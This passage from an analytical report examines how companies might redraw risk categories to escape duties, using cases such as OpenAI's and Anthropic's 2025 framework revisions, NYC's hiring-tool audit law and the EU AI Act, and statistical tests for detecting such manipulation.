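The crosswalk has to be based on the full texts because companies' own summaries omit some changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the company's April 2025 revision but criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models with extra training for a particular use). None of the twelve entries in OpenAI's changelog mentions this change. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's main version history did not flag that it had dropped its promise to define the next safety level in advance, although a marked-up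 comparison on the same page did discuss it.

### How the comparison worked in medicine

Medical researchers are supposed to register what a trial will measure before it starts. Otherwise they could measure twenty things and report only the three that make the drug look good. A company that chooses its danger categories after seeing a model's test results could similarly pick the ones that make the model look safe.

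Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and disclose any changes. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) broke these rules. The published reports correctly gave 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new.

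The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials:

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5, all online, some also in print |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

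The *New England Journal* replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". It and *JAMA* also said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, which is hard to believe because they were printing many unplanned ones. *Annals* editors wrote that fixing outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". A plan can indeed turn out to be bad, but CONSORT already allows changes that authors disclose. The *BMJ* formally corrected one trial.

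Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correct if the report disclosed the change, regardless of the reason, and their letters did not speculate about motives. This made their findings hard to dispute. They also published their data sheets so that anyone could contest an entry, and they learned of two errors among 756 discrepancies. Someone reviewing an AI framework could likewise publish the crosswalk so that others can contest its entries.

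The *New England Journal* also suggested that readers could check for discrepancies themselves, but checking each trial took the team between one and seven hours. A laboratory's framework is longer than most lists of trial outcomes, and no independent registry holds its official earlier version.

### Trying other taxonomies

The old and new taxonomies are only two of many that a careful assessor might use. To cover the rest, the assessor can run a sensitivity analysis, listing the defensible taxonomies, working out the verdict under each and reporting the share that give the same result.

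Psychologists developed two methods of this kind for choices in data analysis. In a multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016, researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and publish all the results. In a specification-curve analysis, which Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson devised, researchers also sort the results by size and mark the choices behind each one, so that readers can see which choices matter. The three used it to test a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, and few of the 1,728 versions of the analysis they ran gave a statistically significant result.

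The invented bank's AI agent is simple enough for a complete list. Its four kinds of action (record reads, e-mail drafts, refunds and transfers) can form 15 different taxonomies. This table shows how many of them pass if the bank caps each category's expected loss at €10,000, and how many pass if it also caps the average loss per action at €5:

| Taxonomies that count as defensible | Pass the €10,000 cap | Pass both caps |
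|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 9 | 4 |
| The 4 that never mix payments with other actions | 2 | 0 |
| Of those 4, the 2 that separate refunds from transfers | 2 | 0 |
| Of those 4, the 2 that combine refunds and transfers | 0 | 0 |

Under the €10,000 cap alone, the share that pass can be 60%, 50%, 100% or 0%, depending on which taxonomies count as defensible. There are reasonable arguments for both of the last two rows. An analyst could separate transfers from refunds because the average transfer loses 30 times as much, or keep them together because both send money out of the bank. An analyst who wants a particular verdict can therefore get it by choosing the argument that supports it and calling the other taxonomies indefensible.

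With both caps, the agent fails under all four taxonomies that separate payments from other actions, so the bank can reject it without settling the argument about refunds and transfers.

The share depends on how many versions of each taxonomy the analyst lists, so it is not a probability. Suppose an analyst starts with the four taxonomies in the second row and adds three more that divide record reads in different ways but all keep refunds and transfers separate. The share that passes the €10,000 cap rises from 2 of 4 to 5 of 7, although dividing record reads does not affect the verdict. Reporting which choice the verdict depends on is more useful than reporting the share alone.

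An analyst can make the list harder to manipulate by publishing it, with a reason for each inclusion and exclusion, before anyone calculates a verdict. Someone who hopes for the opposite result should be able to add to it. Lists that other organisations wrote before the dispute are also useful, because those organisations could not have had this verdict in mind.

### From a flipped verdict to a motive

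A flipped verdict does not prove intent. People often revise a taxonomy because it gave a verdict that looked wrong, so honest revisions flip verdicts too. The reviewer has to ask how much likelier the evidence is if the change was deliberate than if it was honest or careless. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% probability that a change was deliberate, or odds of 1 to 9. If the evidence is eight times more likely if the change was deliberate than if it was honest or careless, the odds become 8 to 9, which is a probability of 8/17, or 47%. An honest or careless change is still slightly more likely, even after fairly strong evidence.

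The starting probability matters just as much. The same evidence raises a starting probability of 2% to 14%, and one of 30% to 77%. Nobody has a large collection of framework revisions with known motives from which to calculate the right starting probability, so a reviewer should show the result for several.

A reviewer can easily count the same clue twice. Three clues that are each twice as likely under a deliberate change give a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, but only if they are independent. If a flipped verdict, a rushed announcement and a thin explanation all come from one approaching product launch, the true ratio may be closer to 2, which would raise a starting probability of 10% to only 18%. A reviewer who investigates only revisions that flipped a verdict should account for the flip in the starting probability and not count it again as a clue.

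### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. Seven weeks earlier, its *Deep research System Card* (2025) had rated the model behind its web research tool Medium in all four categories, including persuasion. Without persuasion, the model's overall rating is still Medium, so OpenAI could presumably release it under either version of the framework. The removal would change the release decision only for a model that rated High on persuasion alone, and there is no public sign that OpenAI had one.

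OpenAI may have known more than it published. It released a stronger model, o3, the day after the revision, and had presumably tested it by then. If o3 had come close to High on persuasion, the innocent explanation would be much weaker. OpenAI soon disavowed another possible clue, a suggestion in its deep research paper that its work on persuasion was connected to its decision on whether to offer the model to outside developers. It said the paper was badly worded and the two were separate, and TechCrunch added a correction to its story.

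OpenAI's stated reasons for dropping persuasion don't fit well with how it treated other categories. OpenAI wrote that many of the challenges of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". But under the same document, OpenAI is supposed to contribute to better pandemic preparedness and cyberdefence policy. Those are also society-wide solutions, yet OpenAI still tracks biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its other reason, that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm, is at least specific to persuasion. But nuclear weapons also failed the criteria for tracking, because OpenAI cannot fully study them outside a classified setting, and OpenAI kept them on its research list.

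There is a good innocent explanation for removing persuasion. OpenAI was rebuilding the whole framework around five criteria, which it said drew partly on Meta's framework, and its main competitors did not track persuasion at the time either. It announced the removal and gave reasons. Its position has also been consistent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its 2026 document for legal compliance, has to cover harmful manipulation, but OpenAI argues there that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The document sets three tiers of risk for each of its other categories and none for manipulation. This suggests that OpenAI believes its argument, although the argument also lets it avoid a threshold that could block a release.

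The known facts are about as likely if the change was honest as if it was deliberate. A reviewer who started with a 10% probability of deliberate recategorization should therefore stay near 10%, while still thinking that OpenAI was wrong to leave persuasion off the research list.

### Anthropic and the excluded insiders

Anthropic described its change to the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025 as a "minor revision" to a footnote. The crosswalk looks like this:

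| Who tries to steal the weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal hackers without inside help | Covered | Covered |
| An employee without access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
| An employee with such access, acting alone | Covered | Excluded |
| An employee working for a state, but not "highly sophisticated" | Covered | Excluded |
| A "highly sophisticated" employee working for a state | Excluded | Excluded |

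How minor this is depends largely on how many people are in the third row. Outside readers' guesses range from under a hundred to a few thousand.

Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the standard. Its security that day met the new version, but met the old one only if it could stop an employee with access to the weights. If it could not, the verdict depends on which version is applied. Critics pointed out at the time that outsiders could not tell whether it could.

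Anthropic had already considered insiders by October 2024, when it published non-binding plans for the standard. The plans included an insider-threat programme, multi-person approval for access to the weights, and time limits on that access. They are consistent with either explanation. Anthropic may have had the controls in place and judged that no company could promise they would stop every trusted employee, or it may have found that the controls were not ready.

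Anthropic argued that theft is a small part of the weapons threat, and that the danger at its lower AI research threshold does not depend on theft. The same reasoning would also justify removing criminal hackers from the list of attackers the standard is meant to stop, but they stayed on it.

The timing is weaker evidence of deliberate recategorization than it seems. A company that wanted to loosen a requirement it was about to fail would do so just before the deadline. But people also read the footnotes closely during the final checks before a standard's first use, and notice requirements stricter than anyone intended.

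The strongest point in Anthropic's favour is that it adopted the standard as a precaution. Anthropic explained in its announcement that its policy lets it use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had started preparing even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the protections. A company determined to avoid the duty could have concluded that Opus 4 did not need them either, although that would have been harder to defend. Anthropic also published the change before the release, with a marked-up copy.

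A reviewer might judge the timing and the unevenly applied reasoning each twice as likely under a deliberate change, and the voluntary adoption half as likely. The combined ratio is 2, which raises the probability from 10% to 18%. These are rough judgments, and a security assessment from before 14 May would be stronger evidence than all three observations. If it showed that Anthropic was about to fail the old standard and pass the new one, a ratio of 8 would be reasonable, which would raise the probability from 10% to 47%.

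Even then, the motive could be mixed. A company may sincerely believe that a requirement is excessive, but notice this only because it is about to fail to meet it. Whatever the motive, the best response is probably to ask for the assessment and to ask what now protects the weights from the people in the third row.

### The records a reviewer can use

Both companies gave reasons for these changes voluntarily, but California now requires such explanations. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, SB 53 was enacted on 29 September 2025 and carries civil penalties for violations (*California SB 53*, 2025). Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes as companies that work on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue.

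Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a developer must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Several other rules in the section help with step 5, what the author knew:

- The developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, by default every three months.
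- If it redacts a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

The section requires a justification but sets no standard for how good it must be. The reasons that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 would probably have met the requirement. The section also does not define "material", so a developer that considers a change minor, as Anthropic did with its footnote, may decide that it does not have to justify the change.

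A larger gap is that the duty applies only to the document the developer uses as its California framework. For OpenAI that is the Frontier Governance Framework, in which the company separately promises to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. The thresholds that can halt development are in another document, the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI removed another category from the Preparedness Framework and left the Frontier Governance Framework unchanged, it might not have to justify the change under this rule. Goldacre and colleagues found a similar problem in a trial that had three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period. A reviewer should therefore compare a company's frameworks with each other as well as with their earlier versions.

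The companies' own archives are useful but uneven. Anthropic's page links to old versions of its framework and to marked-up copies of some of them, though not of version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. Google DeepMind (2025) updated its September 2025 announcement with a dated note about the April 2026 revision.

Outside trackers provide copies that the company can't edit. ConductAtlas (2026) saves dated snapshots of companies' policy pages, each with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. In August 2026 it reported that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework had been updated and "now leads with" a piece on cybersecurity, but only the list of suggested articles at the bottom of the web page had changed. The snapshots can prove what a page contained on a given day, but a person still has to read both versions.

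The best time to start checking a framework is before its revision appears. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). After an announcement like that, a reviewer can save the current text, rate the company's existing models under it and publish the ratings with a date. Because the ratings predate the new rules, the reviewer can't be suspected of interpreting the old rules to suit a view of the new ones.

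## Testing many classifications for manipulation

One revised framework gives a reviewer very little to count. A regulator that enforces a tiered rule may hold hundreds of classifications that companies made for themselves, and manipulation that nobody could prove from a single file can leave a pattern across all of them. Four tests look for such patterns:

| Test | Looks for | Needs | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
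| Bunching | Too many cases just below a line | A measured quantity and many cases near the line | Cases moved well clear of the line |
| Direction | Doubtful cases that nearly all end up in the cheaper tier | Independent ratings of the same files | The difference between bad faith and a generous reading of the rule |
| Incentive shift | Labels that change when the reward for them changes | Comparable records from before and after | Manipulation that began before the records |
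| Blind re-audit | Files that an independent assessor would place higher | A complete list and access to the products | Everyone who is not on the list |

None of them can prove why a particular company chose its category. They are more useful for deciding which files deserve an inspector's time.

### Too many cases just below a line

When duties start at a threshold, anyone who wants to avoid them has a reason to stay just below it. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let public bodies choose in advance which firms could compete for a contract, provided its value was below a new threshold. Contracts for construction and services clustered just under the thresholds, as did contracts for goods, to a lesser degree. The manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to anonymous firms, which can hide their owners. This makes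 it harder to believe that officials kept contracts below the thresholds only to save paperwork, though that motive could explain the clustering by itself.

McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, developed the standard test of whether such a pile is larger than chance would produce. The analyst sorts the cases into narrow bins, none of which straddles the line, and fits a smooth curve to the bin heights on each side separately. The test compares the heights of the two curves where they reach the line:

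θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below)

Without a jump, θ is close to zero. Suppose the curves imply 70 contracts in the last stretch below the line and 30 in the first stretch above it, where a stretch is the width over which the analyst smooths the curve. Then θ is ln(30/70), or −0.85, and its standard error is

√(4.8 × (1/70 + 1/30)) ≈ 0.48

The jump is 1.8 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. With twice as many contracts (140 and 60), it would be 2.5 standard errors from zero and would pass.

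A simple count makes the evidence of manipulation look much stronger than McCrary's test does, because it assumes that each contract is equally likely to be on either side of the line. Under that assumption, 70 or more of the 100 contracts would be below the line only about once in 25,000 tries. But small contracts are usually more common than large ones, so more would be below the line even if everyone were honest. McCrary's test allows for this difference, which is why it needs more cases.

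McCrary tried the test on popular elections to the US House of Representatives and on roll-call votes among its members. The test showed a jump at the winning line in the roll-call votes, where leaders can count supporters beforehand, but not in the popular elections, where nobody can fine-tune thousands of secret ballots. So bunching is likely only where people can control the number fairly precisely. The test can miss manipulation if some people push cases down and others push them up, because the movements cancel out.

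Cases can pile up just below a threshold for more than one reason. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) found that officials in Colombia got under a threshold either by reducing a contract's value or by dividing it into several contracts. To find the divided contracts, an auditor has to look for ones that belong together and add up their values.

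A bunching test can't detect manipulation of the Article 6(3) filter in the EU AI Act, because none of the filter's four conditions is a measured quantity. One condition, for example, is that the system performs a narrow procedural task, which gives no scale on which a provider could fall just below a threshold. Some AI laws set thresholds on training compute, which the test could handle in principle, but there are probably too few models near any one threshold. Bunching there also wouldn't necessarily show manipulation, since a developer who stops training early to stay below the threshold really has built a smaller model, which may be what the legislators wanted.

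### Which way the doubtful cases fall

A regulator can still test yes-or-no conditions by looking at who benefits from the doubtful cases. Suppose independent raters, who don't know what the provider chose, pick out 16 of its systems as borderline, and the provider turns out to have chosen the lower tier for 14 of them. If each choice were a coin toss, the chance of 14 or more would be

(120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 ≈ 0.2%

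Even odds may be the wrong baseline, in which case this result is less damning than it looks. Raters call a case "borderline" when they find it hard to classify, but hard cases don't necessarily split evenly between the tiers. A provider that designs its products to meet the exemption will have many that only just qualify. If an honest provider would choose the lower tier for 75% of such cases, it would have about a 20% chance of choosing it 14 or more times, so the result wouldn't be evidence of manipulation.

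The right baseline could also be below half, because the European Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly and cautious companies may choose the high-risk class when in doubt. In that case, 14 out of 16 would be even more suspicious.

Errors can also mostly favour one class without any motive. For example, the language models that rated the German startups tended to err towards the high-risk class. The 16 choices may also not be independent. If the provider applied one lawyer's memo to every product, the regulator has counted a single decision 16 times.

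### Measuring honest disagreement

Careful people disagree about these categories even when they have no stake in the answer, so the regulator needs to know how much. It can ask two independent raters to classify the same 100 files:

| | Rater B: exempt | Rater B: high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: exempt** | 80 | 7 |
| **Rater A: high-risk** | 7 | 6 |

They agree on 86% of the files. But each calls 87% of the files exempt, so two people who guessed at those rates would agree 77.4% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²). Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of agreement, subtracts the agreement expected from chance:

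κ = (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. Both depend on how the cases are divided among the tiers. If each rater had put half the files in each tier, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. Publishing the whole table is therefore better than publishing the kappa alone.

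The table also provides a sounder baseline for the direction test. If the provider replaced rater B and applied the same standard as rater A, about half of their disagreements should go each way, as they do here. At even odds, the chance that all 14 disagreements would put the provider's product in the cheaper tier is 1 in 16,384.

Even this would not prove bad faith. The provider knows its product better than the rater does, and may sincerely take a more generous view of what counts as "narrow". If the independent raters also often disagree with each other, the regulator should probably clarify the rule before fining anyone.

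### When the reward for a category changes

Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, pays hospitals a fixed price for each stay, depending on the diagnosis code. A hospital can therefore earn more for the same care by choosing a more expensive code, a practice known as upcoding. Silverman and Skinner, in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, looked at pneumonia and respiratory infections, for which the top code paid about $2,000 more. They measured how far the top code's share of these cases rose between 1989 and 1996:

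| Hospitals | Rise in share |
|---|---|
| Not-for-profit throughout | 10 percentage points |
| For-profit throughout | 23 percentage points |
| Converted to for-profit | 37 percentage points |

Patients may have become sicker over those years, but it is hard to see why this would have happened fastest at hospitals that changed their legal status. Even if sicker patients accounted for the whole 10-point rise at the not-for-profit hospitals, 13 and 27 points would remain unexplained at the other two groups. Those figures may be too low, because there is some evidence that not-for-profit hospitals in heavily for-profit markets upcoded almost as much as their competitors. After 1996, use of the top code fell significantly in response to lawsuits and bad publicity, which would not have affected how sick the patients were.

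*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) studied a revision of the categories themselves. Medicare had sorted many diagnoses into pairs of codes, with the more expensive one for patients who had complications or were at least 70. From 1988, only complications counted. Older patients without complications moved to the cheaper code, so those who remained in the expensive one were sicker on average, and Medicare adjusted its prices to match. The change affected 43% of Medicare admissions. According to *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control* (Dafny and Dranove, 2006), a hospital could now raise its operating margin by five percentage points or more just by upcoding.

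Hospitals, especially for-profit ones, responded by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most. To separate recoding from real change, Dafny also checked whether hospitals had admitted more patients with the diagnoses that now paid more, or treated them more intensively, and found little evidence of either. An earlier version of *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* estimated the extra payments from recoding at $330 million to $425 million a year.

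Some of this was probably honest. The Fiscal Times' *Incentives Spike Fee-for-Service Health Costs* (2012) notes that Medicare had expected some upcoding when it introduced the codes, because hospitals had kept poor records. A doctor who starts recording real complications once they affect the price is correcting an error. Billing data alone cannot distinguish real complications from invented ones, so somebody has to read the patients' charts.

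The hiring vendor's high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, so a regulator could compare the vendor's stated purpose, the software's functions and customers' use of it before and after that date. If the vendor changes "ranks applicants" to "organises CVs" that autumn but recruiters still open a list sorted by score, it has only changed the label. Removing the score would change the product itself, which is an intended effect of the law. The comparison would miss a vendor that has chosen its words with the Act in mind since it was first proposed in 2021.

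### Auditing files at random

The most direct test is to pick files at random and classify them again. If 10% of the files in the lower tier belong in the higher one, the chance that n random audits miss all of them is 0.9ⁿ. For 29 audits that chance is 4.7%, so the regulator has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Auditing 29 files takes little work, but finding one bad file requires far fewer audits than estimating how many there are. If 3 of the 29 files are wrong, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. To measure a share of about 10% to within three percentage points, the regulator would need roughly 385 audits. To check categories separately, it would need 29 audits for each, or 116 for the four conditions of the Article 6(3) filter.

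The figure of 29 assumes that the auditors recognise every wrong file. If they recognise only 70%, they need 42 audits for the same chance of finding a wrong file. They will also dispute some correct files. Suppose 10 of 100 files are wrong, and the auditors catch nine of those but also dispute 10% of the 90 correct ones. They will dispute 18 files, half of which are correct. A second assessor should therefore look at every disputed file before the regulator imposes a penalty.

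The auditors should not see which tier the provider chose or why. The regulator should also mix in some files that providers declared high-risk, since auditors who know that every file claims an exemption may start looking for reasons to reject it. The auditors also need a demonstration of the product and some records of how customers use it, because a vendor that has relabelled its scorer as a filing tool will pass any audit of the paperwork.

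### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City has already let companies decide whether an AI law covers them. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

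The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to three situations:

- The employer relies solely on the tool's output, such as a score or ranking.
- The employer gives that output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment.

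According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023), this apparently allows employers to use a tool without an audit in any other situation. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how much weight each gives the score.

Splitting a score could also take a tool out of the second situation. Suppose an employer gives the tool's score 50% of the weight, a work sample 30% and experience 20%. The score outweighs each of the other criteria, so the law applies. If the vendor splits the score into "skills" and "motivation" at 25% each, neither outweighs the work sample. The software still determines half the result, but on a literal reading the employer no longer needs an audit, provided that it doesn't use the scores to overrule other conclusions. The city could reply that the two scores are really one output, but the rule does not address this.

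An employer that decides the law does not apply to it has nothing to file. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

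The compliance rate could be anywhere from about 5%, if the law covered all of the other 373 employers, to 100%, if it covered none of them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the rest are violating the law or exempt from it.

They also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One published an audit along with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

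Employers have a reason not to publish an audit even after paying for it. The law sets no limit on bias, but US regulators have long treated a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's as a warning sign. A published audit with such a result could help an applicant sue. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 80%, whereas auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fail this test. Some auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that contained ratios below 80%.

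A regulator with access to every audit could test for bunching at the 80% line. The published audits can't be used for this, because a shortage of results below the line could come from adjusted figures, withheld reports or fair tools.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on a wider search and found 116 audits published by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may not be covered by the law, so the gap does not measure evasion. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers had posted new audits over old ones at the same web address, erasing the earlier results.

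### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

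Before the report came out, Mayuga (2025) told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI and had received no new resources for the law. Mayuga also said it had not received a significant number of complaints, but the test calls make that much less reassuring. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) points out that another city office had offered technical help, which the department did not consistently use when deciding whether a tool was covered.

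All 32 companies had published an audit and so had accepted, at least in practice, that the law applied to them. The 17 potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the way companies published the results. An employer that wrongly considered itself exempt could not have been in the sample, so the 17 problems don't show how many employers evade the law, although they are sometimes read that way.

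The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to look for violations that no one had complained about or to study why complaints were so rare. These steps were the most likely to reach the silent employers. The department may now be in a better position to reconsider. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division, who has made algorithmic decision-making one of his priorities.

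### Evasion, ignorance and exemption

*Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons why an outsider might find no audit, and they call for different responses:

| Reason for the missing audit | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no covered tool | Software contracts; records of how it chose applicants |
| It does not know about the law | An audit or a question soon after the city writes to it |
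| It is still looking for an auditor | Dated requests to audit firms |
| It has complied out of sight, by post or on an obscure page | The documents themselves, on request |
| It has wrongly decided that its tool is not covered | Records showing that the score decides who advances |
| It has an audit and is hiding it | The auditor's invoice |

Hiding a finished audit is plainly evasion. A wrong decision about coverage may be either evasion or an honest mistake, and hiring records can show only that the decision was wrong. If an employer's policy gives the score a minor role, but nobody with a score below 60 has ever had an interview, the policy does not describe what the recruiters do. To show that the employer knew this, the city would need the employer's internal e-mails or the legal advice it received.

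A company can also respond to the law by changing what it does, so that it is really exempt. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, which let it avoid the audit. A vendor that removes the score from its product avoids the audit in the same way.

The city could run an experiment to estimate how many employers are silent because they don't know the law. It would send a letter explaining the law to a random half of the silent employers, then compare the two halves six months later. If 8% of the employers that got the letter and 2% of the others had published an audit by then, the letter would account for about six percentage points. Some of those employers may have already known the law and acted because they now felt watched, so at most six points would come from employers learning about the law.

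### What the EU database could support

The EU database will list companies that claim an exemption, because providers must register even the Annex III systems they consider exempt. New York has no such list. An authority could draw its 29 files from the EU list and ask for the written assessment behind each one. It could also look for similar products in different tiers, such as two CV readers with almost the same description, one registered as exempt and the other as high-risk.

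Trends in the totals would be harder to interpret. If the exempt share of hiring systems rose from 60% to 80%, vendors might be relabelling their scorers, or many new interview schedulers might have come onto the market. To tell which, an authority would have to follow individual products, as Dafny followed admissions and treatment as well as codes. The database should therefore keep old entries when providers update them.

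The entries cannot be used for a bunching test, and without the providers' reasoning they contain too little information for outsiders to run a direction test. Entries for law enforcement and migration go into a non-public section, so outsiders will not see them.

The largest gap is the same as in New York. A provider does not register if it decides that its product is not an AI system or that Annex III does not list its use. Those decisions come before the exemption, so a provider that wants to avoid scrutiny would do better to reach either conclusion than to claim an exemption and appear on the register.

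To find such providers, an authority would have to start with products on the market. It could take 100 products that vendors advertise as recruitment software, look each one up in the database and ask the vendors of any missing products for an explanation. Some will have a good one, such as that their product is a duplicate detector that only follows fixed rules, and others may never have heard of the database.

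## Writing rules that hold when categories are split or merged

Inspectors have less manipulation to look for if companies gain little by redrawing a category. Rule writers can limit that gain at several points, starting with the choice of what the rule classifies.

### Choosing the unit by function

The problem of splitting arose in EU environmental law long before it arose in AI law. A 1985 directive requires an environmental assessment before authorities approve certain projects, and it lets member states set thresholds for some kinds of project. Ireland set them by area, at 70 hectares for new forests, 50 for peat extraction and 100 for land reclamation. In the Burren, a limestone landscape full of rare plants and archaeological remains, a survey found 59 newly reclaimed sites. They averaged about 4 hectares and covered 256 in total, and nobody had assessed any of them.

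In *Commission v Ireland* (Fifth Chamber, 1999), the European Court of Justice held that Ireland had broken EU law by setting thresholds for assessing forestry, land reclamation and peat extraction projects without ensuring that developers could not avoid assessment by splitting them. Ireland already required applicants for forestry projects to count any adjacent land they had planted in the previous three years. But this rule counted only the applicant's own planting, so ten developers could each plant 70 hectares side by side and create a 700-hectare forest without an assessment.

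Defining the unit by what it does is safer. In the planting example, the unit would be all the planting that drains the same bog. For hiring software, it would be everything that together determines who gets an interview, which is roughly how the European Commission's draft treats split architectures. The rule can then place the duties on whoever combined the parts, which would answer much of the suppliers' objection.

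Ireland argued that nobody had proved any abuse of its thresholds. The European Court of Justice replied that proof was unnecessary because the defect was in the law's wording. A rule-writer can apply the same test before a rule takes effect by looking for the easiest split that would avoid the rule.

A unit can also be too large. Ireland pointed out that the reclaimed sites made up less than 1% of the Burren's 30,000 hectares. But averaging the damage over the whole Burren hides that 31 of the 59 sites were in areas proposed for conservation.

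Ireland changed its law to follow the ruling. The European Commission has since decided to take Ireland to court again under the current version of the directive, which also covers peat extraction. A sound legal principle may therefore not be enough to get the assessments done.

### Adding up over time

People can also get around a well-chosen unit by spreading an action over time. Under rules that date from the 1970s, US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. They must add up the cash transactions a customer makes in one business day, but a customer with $45,000 could still avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on each of five days. In 1986 Congress therefore made it a crime to "structure" transactions, which means breaking them up over any period to avoid the report.

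Adding up transactions within a fixed period requires no evidence of motive, but anyone who knows the period can plan around it. The structuring ban avoids this problem because it has no fixed period, but prosecutors have to show what the customer was trying to do. In 1994 the Supreme Court also required proof that the customer knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement within the year.

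The ban also caught people whose money came from legal sources. Government auditors reported in 2017 that this was true in about nine out of ten of the tax agency's structuring cases they could classify. Congress responded in 2019 by limiting the agency's power to seize money for structuring alone.

An AI rule probably needs both a threshold for the running total over, say, any twelve months and a ban on dividing things to stay under it. The threshold would handle most cases with little effort, and the ban would handle the rest. The American experience suggests reserving heavy penalties for companies that hid a real danger.

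### What counts towards the total

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks, depend on a running total. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is among the most advanced and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what belongs in the total:

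| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Initial training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a "parent" model that this one learns to imitate |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

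A developer can't restart the count by renaming an updated model, because the European Commission treats everything the same provider does to a model after its large initial training run as part of that model's lifecycle.

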